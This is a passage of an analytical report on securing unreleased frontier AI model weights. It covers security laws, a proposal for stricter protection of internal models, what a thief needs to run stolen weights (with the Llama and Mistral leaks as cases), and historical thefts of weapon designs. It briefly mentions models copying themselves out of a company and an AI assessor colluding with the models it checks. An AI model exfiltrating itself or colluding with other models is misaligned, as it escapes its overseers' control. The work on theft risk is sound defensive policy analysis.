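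Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine for one violation is about 1.3% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. Because developers write the frameworks themselves, the fines also give them a reason to make fewer or weaker commitments.

Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must protect models throughout their life cycle, including against insiders and against models copying themselves out of the company. They must also describe to the EU's AI Office their security measures and how they use the models, including to develop other models.

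The code binds only the companies that sign it, though others still have to show that they comply with the AI Act. It requires more than the American laws do, but it is less certain to apply to a model that an American company uses only internally, because the Act does not state whether it covers internal use.

### Stricter security for riskier internal models

Under Bearman's "differential security" proposal, which has a floor of roughly SL4, a company's security duty would depend on how its internal models compare with its best public one, not on a planned release date or the amount of training compute. In *Closing the AI Security Gap*, Bearman argues that companies should jointly commit to this by updating their safety policies.

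Each company would first list its internal models, including variants it never intends to sell. The list would cover models built for internal work, helpful-only versions, model organisms and less restricted versions for specialists, such as GPT-5.5 Cyber. An automated process would then select the models that need full testing. Bearman suggests that AI could help with this, but warns that the AI might collude with the models it was assessing.

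The assessment would cover what a thief could do with the weights, what systems the model can reach inside the company, what could happen if someone tampered with the model, and how much more dangerous it might become with different tools or without its safeguards. A company could extend the list to training data and algorithms, publish a timetable for improving its security, and try out measures on the riskiest models before applying them more widely.

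The proposal would fill two gaps that Bearman finds in OpenAI's rule. Some internal models may never undergo the tests that would show a Critical ability, and others may be more dangerous than any public model without clearly reaching that level. A comparison with public models also adjusts over time, because once a company sells an equally capable model, it can move its strictest protection to a newer one.

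When a company compares a model with its released products, it should compare what the weights can do without filters rather than what customers are allowed to do with them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have the same weights, so extra protection for the Mythos copy would do little if a thief could take the Fable copy instead. Comparing a model only with the same company's products could also waste effort, because a company behind its rivals would have to give SL4 protection to an internal model no better than one already on sale elsewhere.

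Bearman does not specify when in training the assessment should happen, so a company could wait until staff were already using the model. Combining the proposal with a forecast before each large training run would solve this, because the company would know early which runs might produce a model riskier than its public ones.

### Objections to an early duty

Early security duties could slow research. After the Hugging Face incident and the warning about Astra, OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its frontier research. Its new monitoring of models' behaviour also required roughly 20% as much computing as the model use it covered. But that monitoring was mainly a response to the risk of models misbehaving rather than being stolen, so the figure overstates the computing needed to secure weights.

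Much of the delay came from moving existing work to more secure systems. If those systems had been ready in July, more of Astra's jobs could have run there from the start, so the delay is partly a reason to act earlier. Some drawbacks would remain, such as slower access to files and tools, and these are a good reason to reserve the strictest rules for the riskiest models.

An early trigger will also impose protections on some models that turn out not to need them. Anthropic applied ASL-3 protection to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model needed it, and reserved the right to return to weaker protection. Even then, the work would have been useful because later models could use the same controls.

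Suppose that preparing early costs *K* if the model turns out to be harmless, and nothing extra otherwise, because the company would have had to do the work anyway. If *q* is the chance that the model becomes dangerous, *r* the chance of theft while defences are unfinished and *H* the expected harm from a theft, preparing early is worthwhile when

*qrH* > (1 − *q*)*K*

With a six-month gap, *r* is 11.4% at the illustrative monthly risk. If *K* is $20 million and *H* is $1 billion, early preparation is worthwhile when the model has more than about a 15% chance of becoming dangerous. If *H* is $10 billion, the threshold falls below 2%. Both thresholds assume that the new defences stop every theft. If they stopped only half, the thresholds would be about 26% and 3%. Developers should therefore tolerate many false alarms when a theft could do very great harm, but not when the model would add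 little to what thieves can already get.

The most difficult objection is that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. Anthropic abandoned its unconditional commitments partly because one company cannot make the industry safe alone. RAND found that nobody could yet achieve SL5, so a company that had promised that level might have to stop training indefinitely.

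The objection is weaker for theft than for many other risks, because a developer that secures its weights also protects its own lead. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models and each has a 10% chance of losing the weights in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 19%. If one company cuts its risk to 2%, the combined chance falls to about 12%, and if both do, it falls to about 4%. The benefit of acting alone would be smaller if thieves switched to the less secure company.

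A company whose internal model is well ahead of every competitor's has less excuse to wait until release to secure it, because thieves cannot get an equivalent elsewhere. Anthropic's promise to delay development when it has a clear lead reflects this reasoning. But the promise applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, which a company may seldom have when its rivals also keep their best models private.

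A legal minimum would reduce the disadvantage of acting first, at least among companies subject to the same law. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to require model developers to secure the systems they control. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already make companies publish plans that cover internal models, so lawmakers could add a minimum level of weight security to those plans. The minimum would not bind developers in other countries, and it would have to rise as models become more capable.

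## Whether a thief could run the stolen model

To run stolen weights, a thief needs an inference stack, which is the code and hardware setup that runs a trained model at a useful speed. Besides the weights, RAND lists only computing power and the architecture as requirements, and a thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. That is a fair summary for a familiar design, but a working copy of a frontier model has more parts, and some parts of an unreleased model may exist only inside the company.

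Intruders with borrowed access, like the Mythos Preview group that Quiroz-Gutierrez describes, avoid the problem because the developer's servers run the model for them.

### What running a model requires

The last two columns of this table are rough judgements about a thief who has the weights but lacks the part in question.

| Part | What it does | Could the thief infer, rebuild or replace it? | Who could probably do it |
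|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Sets which calculations use the weights, and in what order | Infer much of it from the files; rebuild any unusual calculations | Skilled hobbyists for a standard design, a strong research team for a new one |
| Tokeniser | Turns text into the numbers a model reads, and back again | Hard to infer from weights, but small and easy to copy | Anyone who has the file, otherwise specialists |
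| Numerical formats | Set how many bits each weight takes and how to decode them | Usually infer them from the files | Machine learning engineers |
| Code that splits the model over many chips | Lets chips share a model too large for any one of them | Replace it with open-source software, or rebuild it for a new design | Engineers who already run large models |
| Hardware | Holds the weights and does the calculations | Replace it with other chips that have enough memory | Anyone with money for one copy, companies and states for thousands |
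| Prompt format and output settings | Mark who is speaking and control how the model picks each word | Find them by trial and error | Experienced users |
| Agent tools | Let the model edit files, run programs and search the web | Replace them with public tools | Competent programmers |

People disagree most about the architecture. *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* is an online discussion about whether thieves could rebuild an unreleased frontier model from its weights alone. One contributor points out that a weight file lists every table of weights with its size and probably a descriptive name. A specialist could guess from these how many layers the model has and what each one does. The tables don't reveal calculations that have no weights of their own, such as the activation function, a simple formula that a layer applies to its intermediate results.

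A thief can check each guess about the model's design, because a wrong guess usually makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Suppose ten details are missing and each has four plausible options. If every correct guess improves the predictions on its own, the thief needs at most 40 tests. If the model produces nonsense until all ten are right, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, and trying them all at one minute per test would take about two years. A specialist would try the standard options first, and most models use those for most details, so the difficulty depends on how much of the design is new.

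It is usually easier to steal the missing parts as well. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, because it is far smaller and more employees need to know it. Sending 100 megabytes of code at one megabit per second takes about 13 minutes. Contributors to the discussion also expect that anyone who could steal the weights could probably steal some of the code. But a thief who copied a checkpoint from research storage might find no code or tokeniser there.

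The agent tools are the easiest part to replace. *Closing the AI Security Gap* mentions that Claude Code's source was exposed in March 2026. That source might help someone with stolen Claude weights recreate the tools the model works best with, such as those for editing files and running commands. But Claude Code sends its requests to Anthropic's servers, so its source does not show how those servers run the weights. Many free agent tools are also available, so the exposure probably removed only a minor obstacle.

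### Memory for one copy

The chips that run a model need enough memory to hold its weights. A model with *N* weights of *b* bits each takes up *Nb*/8 bytes, so two trillion 4-bit weights take up 1 terabyte. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, has 1.128 terabytes in total, so the model just fits.

| Bits per weight | Memory for two trillion weights | Eight-chip servers needed | Memory left over |
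|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 terabyte | 1 | 128 gigabytes |
| 8 | 2 terabytes | 2 | 256 gigabytes |
| 16 | 4 terabytes | 4 | 512 gigabytes |

The leftover memory limits how much work the copy can do at once, because the model also stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes. If the model has 100 layers and each layer keeps 2,048 numbers per token, at two bytes each, then a token takes up about 0.4 megabytes and 128 gigabytes hold roughly 310,000 tokens. If an agent on a long task uses 100,000 tokens, one server can run about three such agents at once. The real number would be a little lower because the software also needs memory.

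Reducing the weights to 4 bits may make the model less capable. A thief could largely avoid this by using 8 bits and two servers. Neither option is expensive. At $3 per chip-hour, one server costs $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year. Many criminal groups could afford that, so their main difficulty would be finding people who can make the model work.

### What the Llama and Mistral leaks show

Outsiders got Meta's Llama running almost immediately after it leaked in early March 2023. Meta had sent download links to selected researchers, and one of them shared the model on the web forum 4chan. The independent AI researcher shawwn (2023) found the original link among the leaked files, downloaded the model from Meta's own server and was experimenting with it within about 30 minutes.

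Within days, users no longer needed expensive hardware to run the model. The smallest version needed close to 30 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Analytics India Magazine, but users reduced this over the first weekend. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) quotes one who had it running in about 22 gigabytes on 4 March. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran the model at 4 bits per weight and shrank the smallest version to 4 gigabytes. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, describes running it on a laptop that night. By 13 March others had it running on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer, at ten seconds per token, and on a phone at 26 seconds per token.

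Meta had made this easy by supplying code that generated text from the weights. Even so, many early users thought for several days that the model was poor. shawwn blamed a few default settings in Meta's code, which made the choice of words too random and did nothing to stop the model from repeating itself. With better settings, shawwn found that the largest version was close in quality to the best GPT-3 model.

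In January 2024 an early Mistral model leaked in an even more convenient form. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an employee of an early-access customer had released a "quantised (and watermarked)" copy, VentureBeat reported. Quantising a model reduces the number of bits per weight, so the copy needed less memory. Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2, according to The Decoder, so suitable software already existed. The watermark did not stop users from running the copy, and they soon found that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model on most tests.

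Both leaks are good evidence that outsiders can quickly run a small model with a familiar design, but weaker evidence that they could do the same with a frontier model. The largest Llama, which shawwn expected to run on a single rented chip, had 65 billion weights, about a thirtieth as many as the two-trillion-weight model in the example above.

Mistral's release of Mixtral is closer to the case of weights without documentation. According to Willison, the company posted a link to an 87-gigabyte download on 8 December 2023 with no explanation, then published a full description three days later. On the day the description appeared, a reader commented on Slashdot (2023) that people had already run the model at 4 bits in llama.cpp. The comment is second-hand, but it suggests that outsiders needed no more than three days to adapt software to the design. They also had help from Mistral, which had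 prepared changes to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models.

Stolen models are harder to run than open releases like this one suggest. The developer of an open model wants people to use it, so it normally supplies a tokeniser, a description of the design, recommended settings and tested code. Even with this help, outsiders can struggle. A contributor to the discussion of stolen weights recalls that Google's open model Gemma took considerable effort to get working properly, even though people had a paper describing it and an implementation, which turned out to be faulty.

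### Why an unreleased model may be harder to run

A developer has little reason to write clear instructions for a model that only its own staff will use. The model's design may depend on code that researchers are still changing, so a thief could take this week's weights with last month's code and find them incompatible. Unlike staff, the thief couldn't ask the person who changed the code. People trying to copy weapons have faced the same problem.

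Specialised chips may make a stolen model harder to run. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics chips and Google's TPUs (InfoQ, 2025). The weights are numbers that work on any of these chips, but *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) explains that each platform needs its own optimisations. A thief who took code written for TPUs would have to rewrite it for other chips or rent TPUs from Google, which might notice. Someone stealing a public Claude model could look for the Nvidia version of the code instead, but a model that only employees use might run on a single platform and have no other version to find.

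Mistakes in this kind of code can be hard even for the developer to spot. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse. InfoQ lists a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, a wrong setting on TPU servers that corrupted output, and a hidden flaw in the software that translates code for TPUs. This flaw affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The first fault appeared on 5 August. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of updates for customers, did not announce until 12 September that the company had identified all the causes and responded to each.

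A thief would find such faults harder to detect in an unreleased model than in a public one, because the developer offers no public version that the thief could ask the same questions to compare answers. The thief may therefore not know whether a disappointing result comes from the model or from a mistake in running it. Stolen test results would help, because the thief could repeat the tests and compare the scores.

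### Running thousands of copies

A spy agency looking for flaws in a few important programs may need only a handful of copies of the model, but a government that wants to automate research or a company that wants to sell access needs thousands. A thousand servers, which contain 8,000 chips, would cost about $210 million a year at the rate above, nearly three times the reported cost of training GPT-4.

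*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that these costs could make stealing weights less worthwhile. If the computing used for training stays at about GPT-4's level while the computing needed to use a model grows a hundredfold, a thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-sized model, which falls about fourfold each year. The thief still has to pay the much larger cost of running the model.

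The argument is convincing for a thief who wants to serve as many users as the developer does, but less so for one who has a few very valuable tasks and can pay for a lot of computing on each. Another weakness is the assumption that the thief saves only the computing cost of one training run, because a rival without the developer's methods could not reproduce the model for that price.

A thief may have more trouble getting access to chips than paying for them. US export rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but until November 2026 they did not stop Chinese companies from using the same chips remotely. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 opinion by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that placed cloud computing outside the rules. TechSpot's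 *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes how Megaspeed International used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres in Southeast Asia, then sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies.

A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the restrictions on shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres that work as a unified whole count as one. Data centres already providing more than the set amount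 have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has a value of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 chips, or 95 eight-chip servers. One copy of the two-trillion-weight model would use about 1% of that, or one server. The rule therefore does little against a thief who rents one server, but it could seriously hinder a Chinese company that wanted to rent thousands. The limit applies to a data centre's total, though, so even a small customer might have trouble at a site that already serves many Chinese companies.

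The same rule removed the export classification that BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had created for the weights of certain advanced closed models. This makes little difference to theft, since BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and a thief would be unlikely to apply for an export licence.

A Chinese laboratory with government support could probably find enough chips to run a stolen model. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If an eight-chip server uses 12 kilowatts, including cooling, that amounts to more than 125,000 servers. The article adds that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

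The public evidence behind the smuggling estimate is indirect. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Part of the gap exists because China counts goods by where they were made, while Taiwan counts them by where it ships them. The figures also include ordinary servers. The high average prices of shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that many contain AI chips, but they can't confirm the total. Even a tenth of the estimate would be enough for 12,500 servers, though any server used to run the stolen model would have to be taken off other work.

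### Months or weeks

RAND considers it "eminently feasible" for an attacker with the weights to abuse a model without restrictions. One contributor to a discussion of stolen weights estimated that getting a model running would take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years. That estimate assumes the thief has only a list of named weight tables, but the contributor thought the thief would more likely have important parts of the code too, so the two views conflict less than they seem to.

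Estimates in person-months also overstate the delay for a large organisation. Thirty engineers could do 24 person-months of work in under a month if it divided perfectly, which it seldom does. They could also use publicly available coding agents for some of it. The highest estimates apply only to a model so unusual that the thief would have to reinvent its algorithms.

Nobody has publicly tested how long it would take a thief to get a stolen frontier model running, so the times below are judgements based on the leaks, the open releases and the faults at Anthropic. They assume the model has finished training.

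| What the thief has | State-backed laboratory that already runs large models | Criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, tokeniser and working code for chips it can get | Days | Weeks |
| Weights and tokeniser, with a mostly familiar design | Weeks | Months |
| Weights alone, with several new features in the design | Months or longer | Probably never |

The view that a state-backed laboratory would need only days or weeks to run the model is therefore more convincing in most cases. A company such as Moonshot, which has built models with about a trillion weights, already has the servers, software and staff, and would only have to deal with what is different about the stolen model. An agency able to break into a frontier company would also know to look for the code. The barriers could still delay the thief by months if the model was unusual and the thief got only the weights, or if the code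 worked only on chips the thief couldn't use.

Any such delay shortens the thief's lead, as does time spent finishing the training of a stolen checkpoint. A thief who copied Mythos Preview on its first day of internal use and took two weeks to get it running would have had 28 days with it before the announcement, while one who took three months would have had none. GPT-4 stayed in-house for six months, so even the slower thief, copying it on the first day, would have had about three months with it before the public did. A developer can make a long delay more likely by storing the tokeniser and the code that runs the model separately from the weights, so that a thief who breaks into one system does not get all three.

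## Weapons and aircraft whose designs were stolen before they entered service

Governments that stole designs for weapons and aircraft usually needed years to build anything from them, and sometimes never did. A laboratory that already runs large models could probably get a stolen one working within weeks. Historians and officials have studied the design thefts closely, but those thefts are a good guide to the theft of unreleased models only if model weights resemble a design.

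The table covers four early thefts and two cases for contrast, the B-29 bomber and the W88 nuclear warhead.

| What the thief got | When | Original in service | What followed | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium bomb design | June 1945 | August 1945 | Soviet test in August 1949 | One to two years, by a 1950 estimate |
| Concorde papers | By 1965 and for years afterwards | 1976 | Tu-144 flew in 1968 and carried passengers from 1977 | No good estimate |
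| F-35 fighter data | From 2007 | 2015 | Possible help with Chinese stealth fighters | Unknown |
| Norden bombsight plans | 1937 or 1938 | By 1932, in the US Navy | A German mock-up, perhaps a copy | Little or none |
| Three B-29 bombers | From July 1944 | 1944 | Tu-4 flew in 1947 and entered service in 1949 | Perhaps a year or more |
| W88 warhead information | Uncertain; the CIA learned of it in 1995 | About 1990 | Possible help with Chinese warheads | Disputed |

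### The plutonium bomb

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked on the American atomic bomb as a member of the British mission and passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. According to the Nuclear Museum, he specialised in implosion at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. In an implosion bomb, explosives squeeze a plutonium core until it can sustain a runaway chain reaction. Crime Library's *Klaus Fuchs* reports that he handed over the main elements of the design in June 1945, weeks before the first test on 16 July and about two months before the bomb fell on Nagasaki.

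Fuchs did more damage than the other spies at Los Alamos because he knew more of the project. *Oscar Seborer* (Carr, 2020) compares him with another spy there, a technician who probably understood only a few electronic components well. Fuchs attended meetings across the laboratory and had earlier helped design the plant that enriched uranium. Yuli Khariton, a senior Soviet bomb scientist, later wrote that the whole Soviet people should be grateful to Fuchs.

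The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, 50 months after the handover and sooner than American analysts had expected (Burr, 2009, *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*). In 1950 Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet work by one to two years (*Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*, Papers Past). If Dean was right, the Soviets would have needed 62 to 74 months without Fuchs, so he saved them between a fifth and a third of that time.

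Dean made this estimate long before Soviet records became public, and the historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that anyone can measure the saving. In replies to readers of *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015) explains that the Soviets did not fully trust the stolen information and redid all the work themselves. Most of the effort in making a bomb goes into producing the plutonium or enriched uranium, and the Soviets had to work out most of that on their own. When former Soviet intelligence officers claimed the credit in the 1990s, the scientists published records of their own work. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* reports that the scientists agreed the intelligence had helped them avoid mistaken approaches, but said it had left many questions unanswered.

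Stolen information alone had not been enough during the war. Soviet spies supplied a running commentary on the American project, according to The Independent's review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, but the Soviet programme was still far behind in 1944. It sped up after Hiroshima, when Stalin gave it the country's best scientists and thousands of forced labourers.

Fuchs's handover would have been almost as valuable to the Soviets if he had waited until September 1945. They would have lost about three months, but they would still have needed the information, because the bombing of Japan revealed that the bomb worked but not how to build it.

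### Concorde and the F-35

Soviet agents began collecting Concorde documents more than a decade before the airliner entered commercial service. Sergei Pavlov, who ran the Paris office of the Soviet airline Aeroflot, recruited informants to infiltrate the Toulouse factory where the French built their share of the aircraft, according to Klein in History.com. France deported Pavlov in 1965 after finding plans for the landing gear in his briefcase, but other agents later took thousands of documents.

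The Soviet Tu-144 first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde, but did not enter passenger service until November 1977, nearly two years after Concorde. The programme lost four years after a Tu-144 crashed at the 1973 Paris Air Show, according to The National Interest's *Tu-144*. The aircraft also needed afterburners, which burn extra fuel in the exhaust, to stay supersonic.

The stolen papers may have helped the Soviets to fly first, but they did not give Soviet industry an engine as good as Concorde's. The Tu-144 did poorly for other reasons too. *1973 Paris Air Show Tu-144 crash* cites the historian Howard Moon, who suspects that high costs, an overstretched design bureau and the aircraft's fading prestige led Soviet leaders to lose interest.

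The F-35 case involves much more data, but it is much less clear what the thief did with it. Hackers had entered the networks of two or three contractors by 2007, while the US Air Force was still testing prototypes, according to Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project*. The Diplomat (2015) reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden list radar designs and detailed engine schematics among the targets.

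The 50-terabyte figure often given for the F-35 theft comes from a National Security Agency slide and covers data from many American defence and government networks, according to The Washington Free Beacon. The F-35 programme office said the documents showed only unclassified data about the aircraft, according to The Washington Times (2015), and China denied the theft. The evidence is firmer in the separate case of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who admitted in 2016 to stealing data on American military aircraft for years and selling it to Chinese design centres. The data reportedly included files on the F-35 and the older F-22, as AIN (2016) recounts.

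China has since built two stealth fighters, the J-20 and the J-31, that observers often compare with the F-22 and the F-35. The head of the company behind the J-31 boasted that it would beat the F-35, though most experts doubted this. The J-20, which resembles the F-22, entered service in 2017. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, judge it inferior to the F-22 because radar can detect it more easily from the side and rear and because China could not make a suitable engine, despite spending about $22 billion on engines between 2010 and 2015. Their account ends in early 2019, so it does not show how good Chinese fighters are now.

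### Plans that nobody used

Herman Lang worked for the company that made the Norden bombsight, a mechanical computer that worked out when a bomber should release its bombs. He gave the plans to Germany before the Second World War, but the US Navy already had the sight by then.

Accounts conflict on what Germany did with the stolen Norden bombsight design. The Engines of Our Ingenuity states that Germany never used the device because it had committed to dive-bombing. Weapons and Warfare describes a German mock-up that engineers compared with their own, simpler Lotfe 7. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Germany had copied the Norden's design by the time America entered the war.

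Even a good copy of the Norden bombsight would have gained Germany little. According to Smithsonian, the Norden did not perform notably better in combat than other countries' sights. In the October 1943 raid on Schweinfurt, only one bomb in ten landed within 500 feet of the target, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Norden M-9 Bombsight*.

Germany had wasted early intelligence before. In 1906, Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship armed almost entirely with big guns. According to Gilli and Gilli, German shipyards had known of the idea since 1903 but kept developing obsolete designs until late 1905. Admiral Tirpitz, who led the navy, feared that more expensive ships would lose him political support. Once Germany decided to copy the Dreadnought, it caught up within three to five years.

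### A captured bomber and a disputed warhead

During World War II, the United States refused the Soviet Union's request for B-29s. Three of the bombers then made emergency landings on Soviet territory. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber*. Engineers took one apart, flew another and kept the third as a reference, CBS News reported.

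Producing more aircraft was difficult even with a complete one to copy. Mike's Research's *Soviet Tupolev Tu-4 Bomber* (2023) counts 900 factories and research institutes in the project and 105,000 drawings. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, less than two years after the order, and entered service in 1949. The Soviet air force had not expected a heavy bomber of its own design until the early 1950s, according to Ingenium's *An American in Moscow*, so copying probably saved at least a year.

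The W88 is a compact American warhead for submarine missiles. In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a classified Chinese document containing secret information about it. The CIA later believed that Chinese intelligence had sent the informant, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* recounts. China may have had the information for years by 1995, so the theft could have happened before the warhead entered service.

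American officials disagreed about how much China had gained. A congressional committee concluded that stolen secrets had helped China build and test modern warheads (report reproduced as RRojas Databank, *PRC Theft of U.S. Nuclear Warhead Design*). The intelligence agencies concluded only that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's work on future weapons (Congressional Research Service, *China*). The agencies also credited contacts with foreign scientists, conferences and published material (Carnegie Endowment, 1999).

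Jay Davis, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, said that even with the blueprints China would need years of experiments and engineering to build the warhead. According to Cole's *Strategic Weapons* (1999), critics dismissed this as an attempt to play down lax security. Davis had a motive to minimise the loss, but the Soviet bomb supports his point, since it took four years even with Fuchs's help.

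### Why complex weapons resist copying

Gilli and Gilli argue that copying a weapon saves time only if the thief's own industry can build it and the stolen plans come with the knowledge of how to build it. They say both conditions were common before the First World War but are now rare because weapons have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 uses 5.6 million.

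The first condition kept the Soviet navy from using information a spy ring gave it on how to make America's quiet submarine propellers. Soviet milling machines could not cut metal precisely enough.

The second condition fails because much of the knowledge is tacit, meaning people learn it through experience and cannot fully write it down. Gilli and Gilli quote the former defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Their best example is Fogbank, a secret material in American nuclear warheads. When the United States tried to make it again, it found few records of the process, and almost all the experts had left. Remaking the material took ten years and more than $90 million.

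They also cite a 2017 study that found restarting F-22 production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of buying another 194 aircraft. This is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because a new production line also needs tools, suppliers and buildings.

Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, gave espionage more credit. In remarks quoted in The National Interest's *China Knows All About the F-35 and F-22* (2019), he said it cuts costs and speeds up foreign weapons programmes. A thief can gain these benefits without matching the original. Testimony in USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* argued in 2014 that manufacturing was no longer an obstacle for China, and that better factories combined with foreign technology explained its improving weapons. The trouble with the J-20's engine suggests that manufacturing was still an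 obstacle for the most demanding parts.

Gilli and Gilli may also understate how much China gained. They observe that the J-20 took about as long to develop as the F-22, roughly 20 years. But the United States began with the world's leading aircraft industry, while every combat aircraft China had built was based on Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. China took no longer despite starting so far behind, which suggests that it had considerable help, whether from espionage, purchases or foreign partners. They also put China's cost saving at 14 to 20%, but the prices they cite, $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply a saving of 16 to 30%.

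The objection that matters most for AI concerns software. The political scientist Michael Horowitz had warned that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as it shared more with commercial products, and he discussed his disagreement with Gilli and Gilli in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*. Gilli and Gilli consider software the hardest part of a fighter to copy because it has to fit the aircraft's hardware exactly. Their argument works well for flight controls but much less well for a language model, which can run on several kinds of chip.

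### Designs and finished weights

A thief who steals a design still has to turn it into a working product, but stolen model weights are ready to use. The developer's engineers have already applied what they know but cannot write down in training the model, so the thief benefits from that knowledge without having to learn it. The Fogbank problem therefore hardly arises for someone who only wants to use a finished model.

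The closest historical match to a stolen model is Ramp Tramp, one of the captured B-29s. Mike's Research recounts that the Soviets flew it for nine years and eventually fitted it with Soviet engines, much as a thief might run stolen weights on different chips. But the Soviet Union had to mobilise its aircraft industry to get more bombers, whereas a thief can copy a two-terabyte model in about half an hour at a gigabyte per second.

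Tacit knowledge matters again if the thief wants to build a better model. In 1951, Soviet scientists tested a bomb that weighed half as much as the Nagasaki design and had twice the power, according to Weapons and Warfare. They understood the American work well enough to improve on it because they had redone it themselves. A company that only ran stolen weights would learn little about how to train a successor, though the model itself might help with the research, which no blueprint could do. If models come to do most AI research, this part of Gilli and Gilli's argument will weaken too.

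A stolen model, unlike a stolen bomb design, requires an industrial base only for use on a large scale. Chips are the nearest equivalent of plutonium, because stealing a model does not provide them. But the Soviets needed a plutonium industry to test even one bomb, while a thief can run one copy of a large model on a single rented server. The bomb is therefore a fair precedent for a state that wants thousands of copies, but a poor one for a spy agency that needs a few.

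### How quickly the prize loses value

The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, was still useful when it entered service five years after the original, but a stolen AI model would be of almost no use to a rival that needed five years to get it running. If a stolen product keeps its advantage for *L* months and the thief needs *t* months to put it to use, the share of the advantage left is 1 − *t*/*L*.

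For example, if a fighter design would give an advantage for 30 years but takes the thief 15 years to build, the thief gets half of that advantage. A thief who copied Mythos Preview on its first day of internal use would have been about 5.4 months ahead of competitors, assuming competitors needed four months after its announcement to match it. Two weeks of preparation would have left the thief about 90% of that lead, and three months would have left 44%. The short duration of a model's lead can therefore cancel the benefit of not having to build anything, but only if the thief is slow to use the model.

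This applies mainly to rivals who need to be at the frontier. After newer models overtake a stolen one, a criminal can still use it for whatever it could do on the day of the theft, unless the targets have improved their defences.

### Entering service is not the same as release

These cases are poor evidence for a theft premium, because an enemy still cannot buy a weapon after it enters service. The Soviet Union could not buy a B-29 in 1944, and China cannot buy an F-35 now. But a rival that waits for an AI company to release a model can often buy access to the model or distil it. The weapons are more like a model that a company only uses internally, which outsiders cannot buy.

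Concorde is the only one of the six that its makers intended to sell commercially. It is also the only case in which early theft offered a plausible reward that later theft could not, the prestige of flying first. The Soviet aircraft flew two months before Concorde but still finished behind it in service. A rival that used a stolen model to announce a result first might likewise win attention without gaining a lasting lead.

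The Norden and Dreadnought cases apply to model weights almost unchanged, because the obstacle was the thief's plans rather than the technology. Germany had committed itself to dive-bombing in the first case and to cheaper battleships in the second. An agency might likewise steal a model and leave it unused because its leaders distrust foreign software or prefer to fund their own laboratory. These cases are a reason to discount the value of a theft when the thief has no clear use for the model, but not when a capable rival has been trying to build the same thing.

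## Judging the damage when the stolen model has not been tested

A damage assessment is an estimate of what a thief gained and what harm could follow. After a suspected model theft, investigators have six questions to answer, and most are harder to answer if the model is unreleased.

| Question | Main evidence | Extra difficulty with an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Did the weights leave? | Network and access logs | Researchers often move large checkpoints, so a theft stands out less |
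| Which version did the thief take? | File records and watermarks | The developer may have many checkpoints and variants |
| Who has it now? | Traces of the intrusion, intelligence reports | A rival has more reason to hide a model that nobody else has |
| What can it do now? | Test results and records of misuse | There may be neither |
| What could it do after further training? | Experiments on the developer's own copy | Much of the training may be unfinished |
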